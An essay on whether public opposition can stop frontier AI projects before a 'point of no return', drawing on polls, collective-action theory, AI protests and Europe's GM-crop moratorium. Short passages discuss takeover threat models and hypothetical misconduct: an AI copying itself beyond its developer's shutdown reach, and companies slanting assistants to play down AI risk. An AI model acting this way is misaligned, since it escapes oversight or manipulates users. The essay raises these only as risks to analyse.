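# Can public opposition halt a powerful AI project before it is too late?

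## The question, its terms and the main answers

Public opposition to an artificial intelligence (AI) project is action by people outside its leadership to stop or limit the project. It includes votes, protests, lawsuits, strikes, boycotts and an engineer's refusal to work on a system. The hardest case is the frontier AI project, an effort by a company or a state to build AI more capable than any that exists. Some of these projects aim at superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

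People object to powerful AI projects for many reasons, from lost jobs to the fear of human extinction. Opponents of most technologies can try again after they lose. People who fail to block a dam, for example, can still pull it down fifty years later. Superintelligence might be different, because the system or the few people who command it might be able to defeat every later attempt. Opposition to AI may therefore have a deadline, and the question is whether large numbers of people can halt a powerful project before then.

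### What "omnipotent" could mean

The point of no return is the moment from which nothing people could feasibly do would stop an AI or those who control it. Popular versions of the question speak of stopping AI before it becomes "omnipotent", but nobody can test for unlimited power, and an AI could be unstoppable without it. The point of no return gives "omnipotent" a meaning that can be checked, at least in principle. On any given date, that point is still ahead if people could feasibly end the work, for example by cutting the electricity, seizing the chips or winning a court order. An action that is physically possible but that nobody could organize in time does not count.

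The best-known form of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014) led an online discussion of the term in *Superintelligence 7*. One participant suggested that the United States had such an advantage in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so the destruction of a few cities would probably not have defeated it. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world that way, a small group inside it would have struggled to. The discussion did not settle the 1945 case, but it shows how demanding Bostrom's definition is. The holder must be able to defeat everyone else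 even after they have survived a first attack, and a country may be able to do that where a company could not.

The point of no return can arrive without any such advantage. A system might destroy civilization and itself along with it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the chance to stop a system can also disappear years before the system does anything dramatic, and gives three examples in which no AI has yet seized power. In the first, a superhuman system is still isolated, but rivals will soon release their own and there is no time to talk them out of it. In the second, weaker systems earn so much money throughout the economy that no government will slow them down. In the third, persuasion software has damaged public debate so badly that people no longer listen to warnings. Kokotajlo is concerned with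 the influence of people who work to reduce AI risk, but the reasoning also applies to the wider public. Kokotajlo also allows that this influence may be lost gradually, with no single day marking its end.

### What a frontier project needs

A lever is something a project needs and other people can withhold. Knowing how a company makes a model helps show where the levers are. In training, a very large number of specialized chips process enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. The result is a file that the developer or a customer can run to answer questions or carry out tasks, which is called inference. According to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Barnett puts the largest open-weight models, whose parameters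 anyone can download, at about one terabyte, small enough for an ordinary hard drive.

Most of the money goes on compute, meaning the chips and running time for both stages. The research group Epoch AI estimates, from second-hand reports that it treats with some caution, that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to computing for research and development, $2.7 billion to inference and $2.9 billion to staff. The final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of the spending. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI put final training runs at about $500 million out of $5 billion in research computing, with the rest going to experiments, artificial training data and other research. A law that banned only the final run would leave most of this work legal, though the company would have no new model to sell.

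| What the project needs | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|
| Chips | Chip designers, the few factories that make advanced chips, their equipment suppliers, and governments through export controls |
| Land and buildings for data centers | Landowners, local councils, voters and courts |
| Electricity | Utilities, grid operators and their regulators |
| Staff | The researchers and engineers themselves |
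| Capital | Investors, lenders, parent companies and paying customers |
| Legal permission | Legislatures, regulators and courts |
| A training run | The developer, the owner of the data center, or a government able to inspect and close it |
| Inference | The same parties while the model stays private; nobody reliably once copies are public |

A small number of people and companies control some of these levers. Barnett notes that a few factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips, and that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier. The largest data centers also have fixed locations, power connections and neighbors. In a November 2026 report, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI named SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data center and estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had just 7 percent of its capacity.

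According to Epoch AI, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Opponents of frontier projects would therefore not have to switch off most AI chips, but they would have to prevent a project that lost its own chips from renting someone else's.

### Four outcomes and two opponents

A halt means an end to work on more capable systems. A global halt would end that work in every company and country, though today's chatbots could keep running. If only one company or state halts its project, its rivals carry on and may build the same system.

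A delay is weaker than a halt, because the work only slows down, or stops and later resumes. A moratorium, which is a halt declared for a period or until some condition is met, becomes a delay if it lapses. Moving a project usually counts as a delay too, since a developer who loses one site and builds at another has lost months. Some people want a delay for its own sake. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and co-authors, as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence. Delaying the point of no return by two years gives people two more years in which resistance can work, and the value of the delay depends on how they use that time.

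The remaining outcome is that the project continues but builds something different, perhaps a system with a reliable off-switch or a narrow tool for medicine. Barnett calls this steering, and observes that a government would need largely the same monitoring to steer or slow AI development as to halt it.

Whether the opposition deserves credit for any of these outcomes depends on its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the opposition. If a developer cancels a data center because it lacks customers, the protests against the data center did not cause the cancellation.

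Opponents also have to know whether they are resisting the organization that builds the AI or the AI itself. The organization can hire lawyers and lobbyists, but it also has executives, shareholders, money and a reputation to protect, so opponents can frighten it, bargain with it or take it to court. The AI has no career to threaten, so to stop it people must cut off its chips and power or delete every copy, which is hard because files are easy to copy. The common suggestion to unplug the AI leaves open who would do it and whether everyone who controls its power supply would agree.

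As long as the system runs only on its developer's machines and under its control, pressure on the company also affects the system. If the AI copies itself to other servers, the company can no longer carry out a shutdown order, even if it wants to. Public opposition can also fail when the AI obeys the company perfectly. A company whose models do the work of its staff has little to fear from a strike, and one with a large enough lead in power might have little to fear from a government.

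### Four answers

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks public opposition can stop frontier AI, and that moral disgust will contribute more to stopping it than law will. Miller first predicted this in 2023, arguing that stories since *Frankenstein* have left people with a latent fear of thinking machines, and that real harms will direct this fear at actual companies. Miller expects the triggers to include unemployment among educated professionals, who would have the time and savings to organize, as well as sexual uses of AI and killings with hacked cars or drones.

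Miller argues that once enough people see AI research as evil rather than merely risky, the stigma begins to deprive the field of workers, money and services. Researchers leave, because they are used to prestige and can earn good money elsewhere in software. Investors sell, and because stigma spreads by association, a large company's share price falls until it closes or sells its AI division. Suppliers, banks and landlords refuse to do business with AI companies. Legislation then becomes easier to pass, as Miller thinks it did for chemical weapons after the First World War and for human cloning in the 1990s, and ordinary people help enforce it by reporting offenders. Miller thinks a few million influential and committed activists could be enough, since they would already far outnumber the industry.

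By September 2025 Geoffrey Miller had moved from predicting a backlash to calling for one. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, Miller (2025) urged American conservatives to "stigmatize and ostracize anyone trying to build ASI", or artificial superintelligence, and argued that regulation and treaties would not be enough without that stigma. To the objection that China would go ahead anyway, Miller answered that both countries are racing toward the same disaster, and that a government which understood this would have no reason to cheat on a ban. The moral reaction Miller wants is not yet widespread. Only a minority of people had come to treat AI as a moral issue in research from the laboratory of the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, who follows it up in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). Charlie Harrison, who has studied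 protests against earlier technologies, defends a more modest version of Miller's answer, that protesters have sometimes restrained technologies with powerful commercial or military backers.

The opposing view is that useful technologies spread whatever people think of them. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who went on to run Microsoft AI, argues in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025) that inventors quickly lose control of what they release. Thomas Edison, for example, built the phonograph to preserve people's thoughts and to help the blind, and was horrified when most buyers just wanted music. Suleyman uses "containment" to mean the ability to control, limit or if necessary close down a technology at any stage. He sees few lasting examples of it in history, because societies that refused a major technology eventually adopted it. He does not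 conclude that technologists may do as they like, since the choices they make when developing a technology can still shape what follows.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believe that humanity can stop AI, but only for now. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the book's website, they point out that the United States holds back new drugs, housing and nuclear power, and even requires hairdressers to take an exam. They think much of this regulation is excessive, but argue that a society that can obstruct so much could also obstruct one technology that would kill everyone. Once a rogue superintelligence exists, they write in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the same site, humanity "has essentially already lost". Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, similarly argues that governments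 could lose their power to restrain AI before anyone noticed.

If power lies in organized groups more than in single minds, the point of no return may never come. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) denies that superior intelligence alone decides who ends up in control. Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who struggles all day for a pot of water, with an average person today, who can order drinks from across the ocean because of the society around them. An AI somewhat cleverer than any human would likewise depend on what society let it have, such as property, legal rights or a position of trust, and people could refuse to grant these. Grace still considers the danger a reasonable concern, and guesses that AI systems may be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating.

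### The steps opposition must complete

For public opposition to halt frontier AI in time, people have to get through a series of steps:

1. Enough of them come to see the project as a danger. A warning shot, a visible harm short of catastrophe, might speed this up.
2. They organize in spite of the free-rider problem: each person gains from a halt whether or not they helped to win it, so too few join.
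3. They gain control of a lever, or persuade the officials, investors or employees who hold one.
4. Pulling it ends the work, and the project cannot move, find a substitute or wait.
5. Rival projects stop too, or lack the means to build the same thing.
6. All this happens before the point of no return.
7. The halt lasts as long as the danger does.

A chain like this is fragile. If each step had an 80 percent chance of success, given success at the earlier steps, the whole chain would succeed about one time in five. At 95 percent a step, it would succeed about 70 percent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out the opposition's ability to use several levers at once. Three independent levers with a 30 percent chance each would give a 66 percent chance that at least one worked. But real levers are rarely independent. A national government determined to have the project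 could override a local council, supply the missing capital and relax the law, all in the same year.

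## How public worry becomes organized pressure

A poll of 2,140 US adults, published in October 2026 by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said too quickly. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, but only about half wanted the same for promoting innovation, according to the Associated Press (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

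Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 38 percent of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. The combined 73 percent doesn't show that most adults consider extinction likely, since a person can be "somewhat concerned" about something they consider unlikely. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Someone with the first worry may want stricter rules for users and have no objection to a more capable model.

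Answers also depend on wording, so it helps to compare several polls. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) collected five surveys for Our World in Data, all with randomly selected respondents. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, while most of the rest chose a middle option. In the Ipsos survey, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent called it "extremely good".

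The trend in public concern is less dramatic than the totals. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked people whether they are more concerned or excited about AI in daily life. The share who are more concerned rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent in the three years since, even as AI became far more capable. Because the question is about daily life, it may miss a growing fear of the most advanced systems. In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans consider the risks of AI very serious.

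Only a minority of these people want a halt. When Quinnipiac gave adults four options for what US companies should do, 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, which amounts to a moratorium, and 47 percent chose to slow down. A CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also found that the public wants to slow development without stopping it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. A movement for a halt therefore starts with the support of about three in ten American adults, and a politician who offers safety standards instead could satisfy many of the others.

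### Worry and priority

Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that changes nobody's vote, and AI ranks low among the issues Americans vote on, though how low depends on the question asked. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which people could name many issues as important to their vote. In that survey, 35 percent named AI, compared with 85 percent for the economy, 69 percent for health care and 64 percent for the war with Iran.

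When voters have to choose their top issues, few pick AI, even among those who think it is likely to drive humanity extinct. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, in which 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6 percent put AI among their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or a quarter of all voters, did not put AI in their top two.

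Jain's title may be unfair to them. People can care about a danger and still think their vote won't reduce it, especially if they trust neither party to act. In July 2026, 51 percent of adults told the Pew Research Center they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI, though stating that preference in a poll doesn't commit anyone to voting on it.

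People in Congress seem to have noticed the low ranking. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Inflation and the cost of living were listed by 93 percent, and AI or data centers by 6 percent. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), taken on election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, about three in ten named the state of democracy, and the rest were split among all other issues.

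AI could still influence elections through other issues, such as the economy. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, 41 percent of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. A voter who loses a job to AI may tell a pollster that the problem is the economy. There was little sign of this by May 2026. When Gallup (2026) asked people that month to name the country's most important problem in their own words, about 37 percent named an economic problem, but only 1 percent named unemployment or jobs. Data centers are another such issue, since people can object to one in their own town whatever they think of superintelligence.

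### Why worried people stay at home

Even people who put AI first may do nothing about it, because of the free-rider problem. The economist Mancur Olson analyzed it in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Those who stay at home enjoy a victory as much as those who marched, and each person knows that one more marcher will hardly affect the result. A purely self-interested person joins only if

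*p × v > c*

where *p* is how much that person's participation raises the chance of success, *v* is what success is worth to them and *c* is what taking part costs them.

Suppose someone believes that a halt would save their life, which they value at $10 million, and that joining a protest would raise the chance of a halt by one in ten million. Their expected gain from joining is one dollar, less than the bus fare to get there. If each of the other 340 million or so Americans stands to gain as much, that person's participation is worth about $340 million to the country. This holds even if everyone is well informed and cares about the outcome. Raising the stakes to human extinction barely strengthens the individual's incentive to join, because even an enormous value is multiplied by a tiny probability.

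Olson concluded that small groups with a lot at stake tend to out-organize large groups in which each member has a little at stake. A handful of AI companies can each expect to gain billions of dollars from a favorable law, so each has reason to pay for lobbyists even if the others pay nothing. Olson also explained that large groups sometimes organize by offering members something outsiders cannot have, such as a trade union's legal help or a farmers' association's cheap insurance, with lobbying as a by-product. A group that campaigns only against superintelligence has few such benefits to offer.

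The theory predicts less protest than actually occurs. People vote, march and go to jail for causes, and many of them act from duty or anger, or because their friends are going, without calculating their effect on the outcome. But free riding is real, and one of the best demonstrations comes from people with a great deal at stake. Before a democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked university students how many other students they expected to attend, then told some of them how many actually planned to go. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to march themselves, according to *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019).

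### How a few people can set off many

Other people's participation can also encourage a person to join. Marching in a crowd of ten thousand is safer and less embarrassing than marching in a crowd of ten. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described each person as having a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins.

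Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom would join a riot once a certain number of others were rioting. These thresholds were 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, and those two are enough to bring in the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would still start, but nobody would join, and the riot would end with one rioter. A survey of their opinions would show almost no difference between the two crowds, but a newspaper would probably describe the first as a furious mob and the second as peaceful people with one troublemaker among them.

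If *F(r)* is the share of people whose threshold is at or below a turnout of *r*, then a turnout of *r* in one round leads to a turnout of *F(r)* in the next. Turnout stops changing when *F(r) = r*. Granovetter also tried crowds of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation grew to about 12.2, the final turnout rose gradually to about 6 people. With a very slightly larger standard deviation, it jumped to nearly 100, although the average person was no more willing to riot.

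So protest can grow while polls stay flat, or stay small despite a high level of worry. Its growth depends on whether there are enough people with low thresholds to bring in the next group. The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that everyone sees everyone else and nobody leaves. It also omits the free riding that Cantoni and colleagues found, in which a bigger crowd keeps some people away. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the action. A march can feel safer as it grows, but a donor may decide that a well-funded campaign no longer needs the money.

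A trigger event can make many people willing to protest at once. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, people in the surrounding communities who had never been activists joined or founded protest groups. The sociologist Edward Walsh, who studied these communities, called such an event a "suddenly imposed grievance". An AI accident might have the same effect, provided that people could see who was responsible and had a group to join.

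Organizations help turn public worry into pressure. In 1960 four black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and within about two months students in dozens of southern cities had copied them. In *The Dynamics of Protest Diffusion* (2006), Kenneth Andrews and Michael Biggs found that news reports carried the idea from city to city, and that sit-ins were more likely where civil rights organizations already had a core of committed activists. Having that core mattered more than having many ordinary members.

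Personal ties also influence who takes part, sometimes more than conviction does. The sociologist Doug McAdam compared 720 volunteers who went to Mississippi in the summer of 1964 to register black voters with 239 who had been accepted but did not go. Both groups believed strongly in the cause, but those who went belonged to more organizations and knew more of the other volunteers. In a Hong Kong experiment, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues paid students to attend a democracy march. This made the students more likely to attend the next year's march without pay, but only if the researchers had also recruited enough of their classmates.

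This suggests that opponents of frontier AI would do better to win over unions, churches, professional associations and parents' groups than to recruit worried strangers one at a time. These groups already have members, money and meeting rooms, and because they exist for other reasons, they have partly solved Olson's free-rider problem. But a union of screenwriters or nurses will probably bargain over how employers use AI, and it may settle for a contract that doesn't restrict frontier training.

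### The 3.5 percent rule

Activists often say that a movement wins once 3.5 percent of the population takes part. The number comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who compiled a data set with Maria Stephan for their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). It covered 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53 percent succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns were also much larger, averaging about 200,000 participants, compared with 50,000 for violent campaigns. Chenoweth and Stephan think size explains much of the difference in success rates, because members of a large and varied movement have relatives and friends among the soldiers and officials the ruler depends on, and some of those soldiers and officials then refuse to obey.

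Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed after 3.5 percent of the population actively participated at its peak. The United States has about 342 million people, so 3.5 percent would be about 12 million. The largest recent American protests fell well short of that. Organizers of the "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump in October 2025 claimed nearly seven million participants nationwide, or about 2 percent of the population.

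Chenoweth has since warned against relying on the number, calling it in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020) a rule of thumb that describes past campaigns, few of which were aiming for it. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5 percent, and at least two that exceeded it failed: a revolt in Brunei in 1962, with about 4 percent of the population, and the Bahraini uprising that began in 2011, with about 6 percent. Hong Kong's 2019 protests also fit the rule badly. Even by the police count, 338,000 people, about 4.5 percent of the population, marched on one day in June. The protests got the government to withdraw an extradition bill, but it refused their demand for free elections, and Beijing imposed a severe security law the next year.

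Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth calculated that fewer than 34 percent of those since 2010 had won, though violent campaigns did worse, at about 8 percent. Some movements may also have been large partly because they were already winning, since joining becomes safer and more attractive when a government is visibly collapsing.

The data also include no campaign to stop a technology. A government can ban something and stay in power, so a ban is an easier demand than the ruler's resignation, and a much smaller movement might win it. But 12 million Americans in the streets would have no direct power over a project in another country. The mechanism Chenoweth and Stephan describe is more useful here than the percentage. For an AI company, the equivalent of soldiers who refuse to shoot would be engineers, suppliers and officials who refuse to cooperate, and a movement's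 chances would depend on how many of them it can reach.

There may be plenty of potential recruits. In Jain's poll, 6 percent of registered voters put AI in their top two issues, which would come to about 10 million people. But these people answered a survey, and the rule is about people who act, usually at some risk.

### Protests and hunger strikes against AI companies

Street protests against frontier AI have been tiny by comparison. PauseAI, an international group that wants a moratorium on the most powerful systems, drew about 60 people to Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, according to Business Insider. In February 2026, PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, marched past several AI companies' offices in the same part of London. MIT Technology Review's reporter estimated the crowd at a couple of hundred and described the march as one of the biggest anti-AI protests up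 to then. The crowd would have to be about 60,000 times as large to reach 12 million. In October 2026, after weeks of alarming news about AI, protesters gathered outside a New York City Council hearing on AI safety. An Associated Press photo caption, published with the story by Ortutay and Sanders, described them as "a small group".

Some opponents have tried to make up for small numbers with personal sacrifice. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the group Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop developing more powerful AI. Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked only that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, publicly promise to stop work on frontier models if the other leading companies did so too. Trazzi ended his strike after about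 a week for medical reasons, Sheremet after a little over two weeks and Reichstadter after about a month. Neither company agreed to their demands.

The hunger strikers got news coverage around the world, which three people with placards would not have gotten. But a hunger strike depends on the target feeling shame, or on an audience that will shame it, and most people had never heard of these strikes. A year later, leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown, as Ortutay and Sanders note. There is no good evidence that the protesters had much to do with this, and the leaders also had their own systems' behavior to worry about.

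Low turnout may also reflect the protests' target more than a lack of public concern. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and the companies' offices are in a few expensive cities. Many more people have turned up to protest against data centers near their homes.

### Disruption and violence

A small group can get attention through disruption. Members of Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco office, and police have arrested several of them. But research suggests that such tactics tend to make protesters less popular. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, describes experiments in which people read about protests for various causes. Participants identified less with protesters who blocked highways or vandalized property, and supported their movement less, even when they had some sympathy with the cause.

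Other groups in the same movement may benefit, however. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that people supported a moderate group more after reading about another group that used radical tactics, because the moderate group then seemed more reasonable. Markus Ostarek and colleagues found some evidence of this outside the laboratory when they surveyed the same British adults before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental organization. The effect was small, and it requires a moderate group that people have heard of, while few people could name one that works on AI.

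Violence carries greater risks. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, Omar Wasow found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in counties near nonviolent protests, especially where police or white mobs attacked the protesters. Violence by protesters shifted news coverage and public concern toward crime and order. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, to separate the effect of the riots from other causes, since rain keeps people off the streets. The riots probably moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans, enough to decide that year's election.

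Riots do not always backfire in this way. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, local voters became more willing to support spending on public schools. But these voters lived close to the rioters and may have understood their grievances. A few armed people with a grudge against a technology can expect less sympathy.

Violent attacks on people who back AI projects have already begun. In April 2026 somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city-county councilman who had supported a data center in his district, and left a note that read "No data centers". Gibson and his young son were at home, and neither was hurt. Days later police in San Francisco arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. PauseAI, which forbids violence, condemned that attack.

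It is too early to measure how these attacks affected public opinion, but polls from the following autumn show no obvious collapse in support for regulation. The attacks are more likely to hurt recruitment. Many of the people a movement most needs, such as an AI company's own engineers, will not join something that might get a colleague shot. In Granovetter's terms, each attack raises their thresholds. A violent fringe also gives the authorities a reason to watch or prosecute peaceful groups, and gives the companies a reason to hide their sites and staff. Fear may lead a councilman to change his vote, but the developer can apply to another council.

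### Persuasion by AI

Unlike earlier movements, opponents of AI face a technology that can argue against them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, measured how well language models persuade people. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The researchers then compared their opinions with those of people who had not heard the arguments. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same kind of model. When the researchers combined the most effective techniques, opinion moved by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. After a month, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of an ordinary conversation remained.

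Packing the conversation with factual claims made the models much more persuasive, while using personal details about the person helped little. But the more persuasive a model became, the more of its claims were false.

Results from real election campaigns are more modest. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk with a model. One that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the usual effect of a television advertisement. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposition voters were closer to 10 points. All these participants had agreed to a political conversation, usually for money. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues argued in 2025 that the main limit on AI persuasion, as for ordinary campaigns, is getting people to pay attention. They estimated that chatbots cost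 $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, a modest saving over the roughly $100 for traditional methods.

AI companies have an advantage here because more and more people take their questions to assistants these companies control. A company could have its assistant play down the dangers of AI in millions of conversations, and a slight slant would be hard to detect. None of these studies tested whether any company does this. Opponents can also use AI to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open-weight model to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model of the time, so a campaign would not need a frontier company's permission or budget.

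Many Americans already share the opposition's worries, so changing opinions may not be what it needs most. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI models raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by almost 20 percentage points. But how well a model changed attitudes did not predict how well it got people to act, and the dense factual arguments that changed opinions most had no such advantage for petitions. Signing a petition takes a few seconds, and nobody has yet shown that a chatbot can get people to strike or to keep attending meetings for a year.

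## What opposition did to earlier technologies

Opponents of earlier technologies had no chatbots to help them recruit, and some of their movements were small. A few still stopped technologies that large companies and governments wanted, or delayed them for years. In 2023 Charlie Harrison compared several of these cases to see what they imply for protests against AI, and examined one, Europe's rejection of genetically modified (GM) crops, in much more depth.

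Harrison was partly answering Mustafa Suleyman, whose examples of technologies that nobody could contain are mostly ones that spread through whole economies, such as electricity and printing. Harrison considers these a poor guide to restraining AI because individual inventors developed many of them, whereas a handful of rich companies build frontier AI with encouragement from rival governments. On this view, campaigning against OpenAI is more like campaigning against Monsanto or a nuclear utility than trying to suppress the printing press. Harrison adds that people can delay a technology for decades even if it eventually spreads.

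### Europe's moratorium on GM crops

Scientists make a genetically modified (GM) crop by inserting DNA, often from another species, into a plant so that it can, for example, survive a weedkiller or produce its own insecticide. Under a 1990 European Union (EU) law, a company that wanted to grow or sell such a crop applied to one member country, and the others could object. By 1998 the EU had approved 16 GM products and another 11 were awaiting approval, according to *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU* (Tiberghien and Papic, 2006).

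At first, few Europeans objected to GM food. Two British supermarket chains sold GM tomato purée in the mid-1990s without incident, according to The Conversation's *GM foods big biotech is quietly winning the war*. But activists were already organizing. An article republished by IATP, an American farm-policy institute, describes how a German campaigner named Haerlin became alarmed about genetic engineering after meeting the American activist Jeremy Rifkin, and later led Greenpeace's international campaign against GM food. By April 1996, when the EU allowed Monsanto to sell GM soybeans, environmental, consumer, farm and church groups had formed a network.

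Opponents of GM crops soon had an opportunity. In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". The scandal made Europeans distrust the officials who had told them their food was safe, although BSE has nothing to do with GM crops. Late that year ships arrived from the United States with unlabeled GM soybeans and maize. Soy and maize go into so many processed foods that shoppers could no longer tell which products to avoid, and Greenpeace began its first Europe-wide campaign on the issue. News of Dolly the cloned sheep, also unrelated to GM crops, followed in February 1997.

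Before 1997, controversies over biotechnology arose in one country at a time. Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, shows that from that year they broke out almost simultaneously across much of Europe. In surveys that Harrison cites, opposition to GM products rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain.

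In December 1996 the EU approved a GM maize from the Swiss company Novartis, over the objections of several member countries. Austria and Luxembourg banned it within months. In April 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food and crops. The EU's scientific committees found the two bans unjustified, but ministers from the member countries declined to overturn them. In 1998 France and Greece banned varieties of GM rapeseed.

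Supermarkets moved even faster. Early in 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products. That summer the food researcher Arpad Pusztai said on television that he had evidence of health risks from GM food, and he quickly lost his job. When an international group of scientists defended him in February 1999, the subject led the British news for over a week, and all the major supermarket chains said they would drop GM ingredients from their own brands. In March, retailers from France, Ireland, Switzerland, Belgium and Italy joined Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer in a similar effort.

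*GMO firms struggle to reap benefits* (Coss, 1999) reported that Monsanto was still confident about its long-term prospects in Europe. By that autumn, according to The Nation's *The Politics of Food*, Deutsche Bank had urged investors to leave agricultural biotechnology altogether. Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, had apologized to Greenpeace for an "enthusiasm" that he admitted could look like arrogance.

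The EU approved its last GM crops under the old rules in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block all further approvals until the EU tightened its law. Under weighted voting they had 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, where national governments meet, and 26 were enough to deny a proposal the majority it needed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could have approved crops anyway if the governments deadlocked, as it had done with the Novartis maize, but chose not to. Because the EU never formally adopted this policy, people call it a de facto moratorium. It lasted until May 2004, by which time the EU had passed some of the world's strictest rules on assessing, tracing and labeling GM products.

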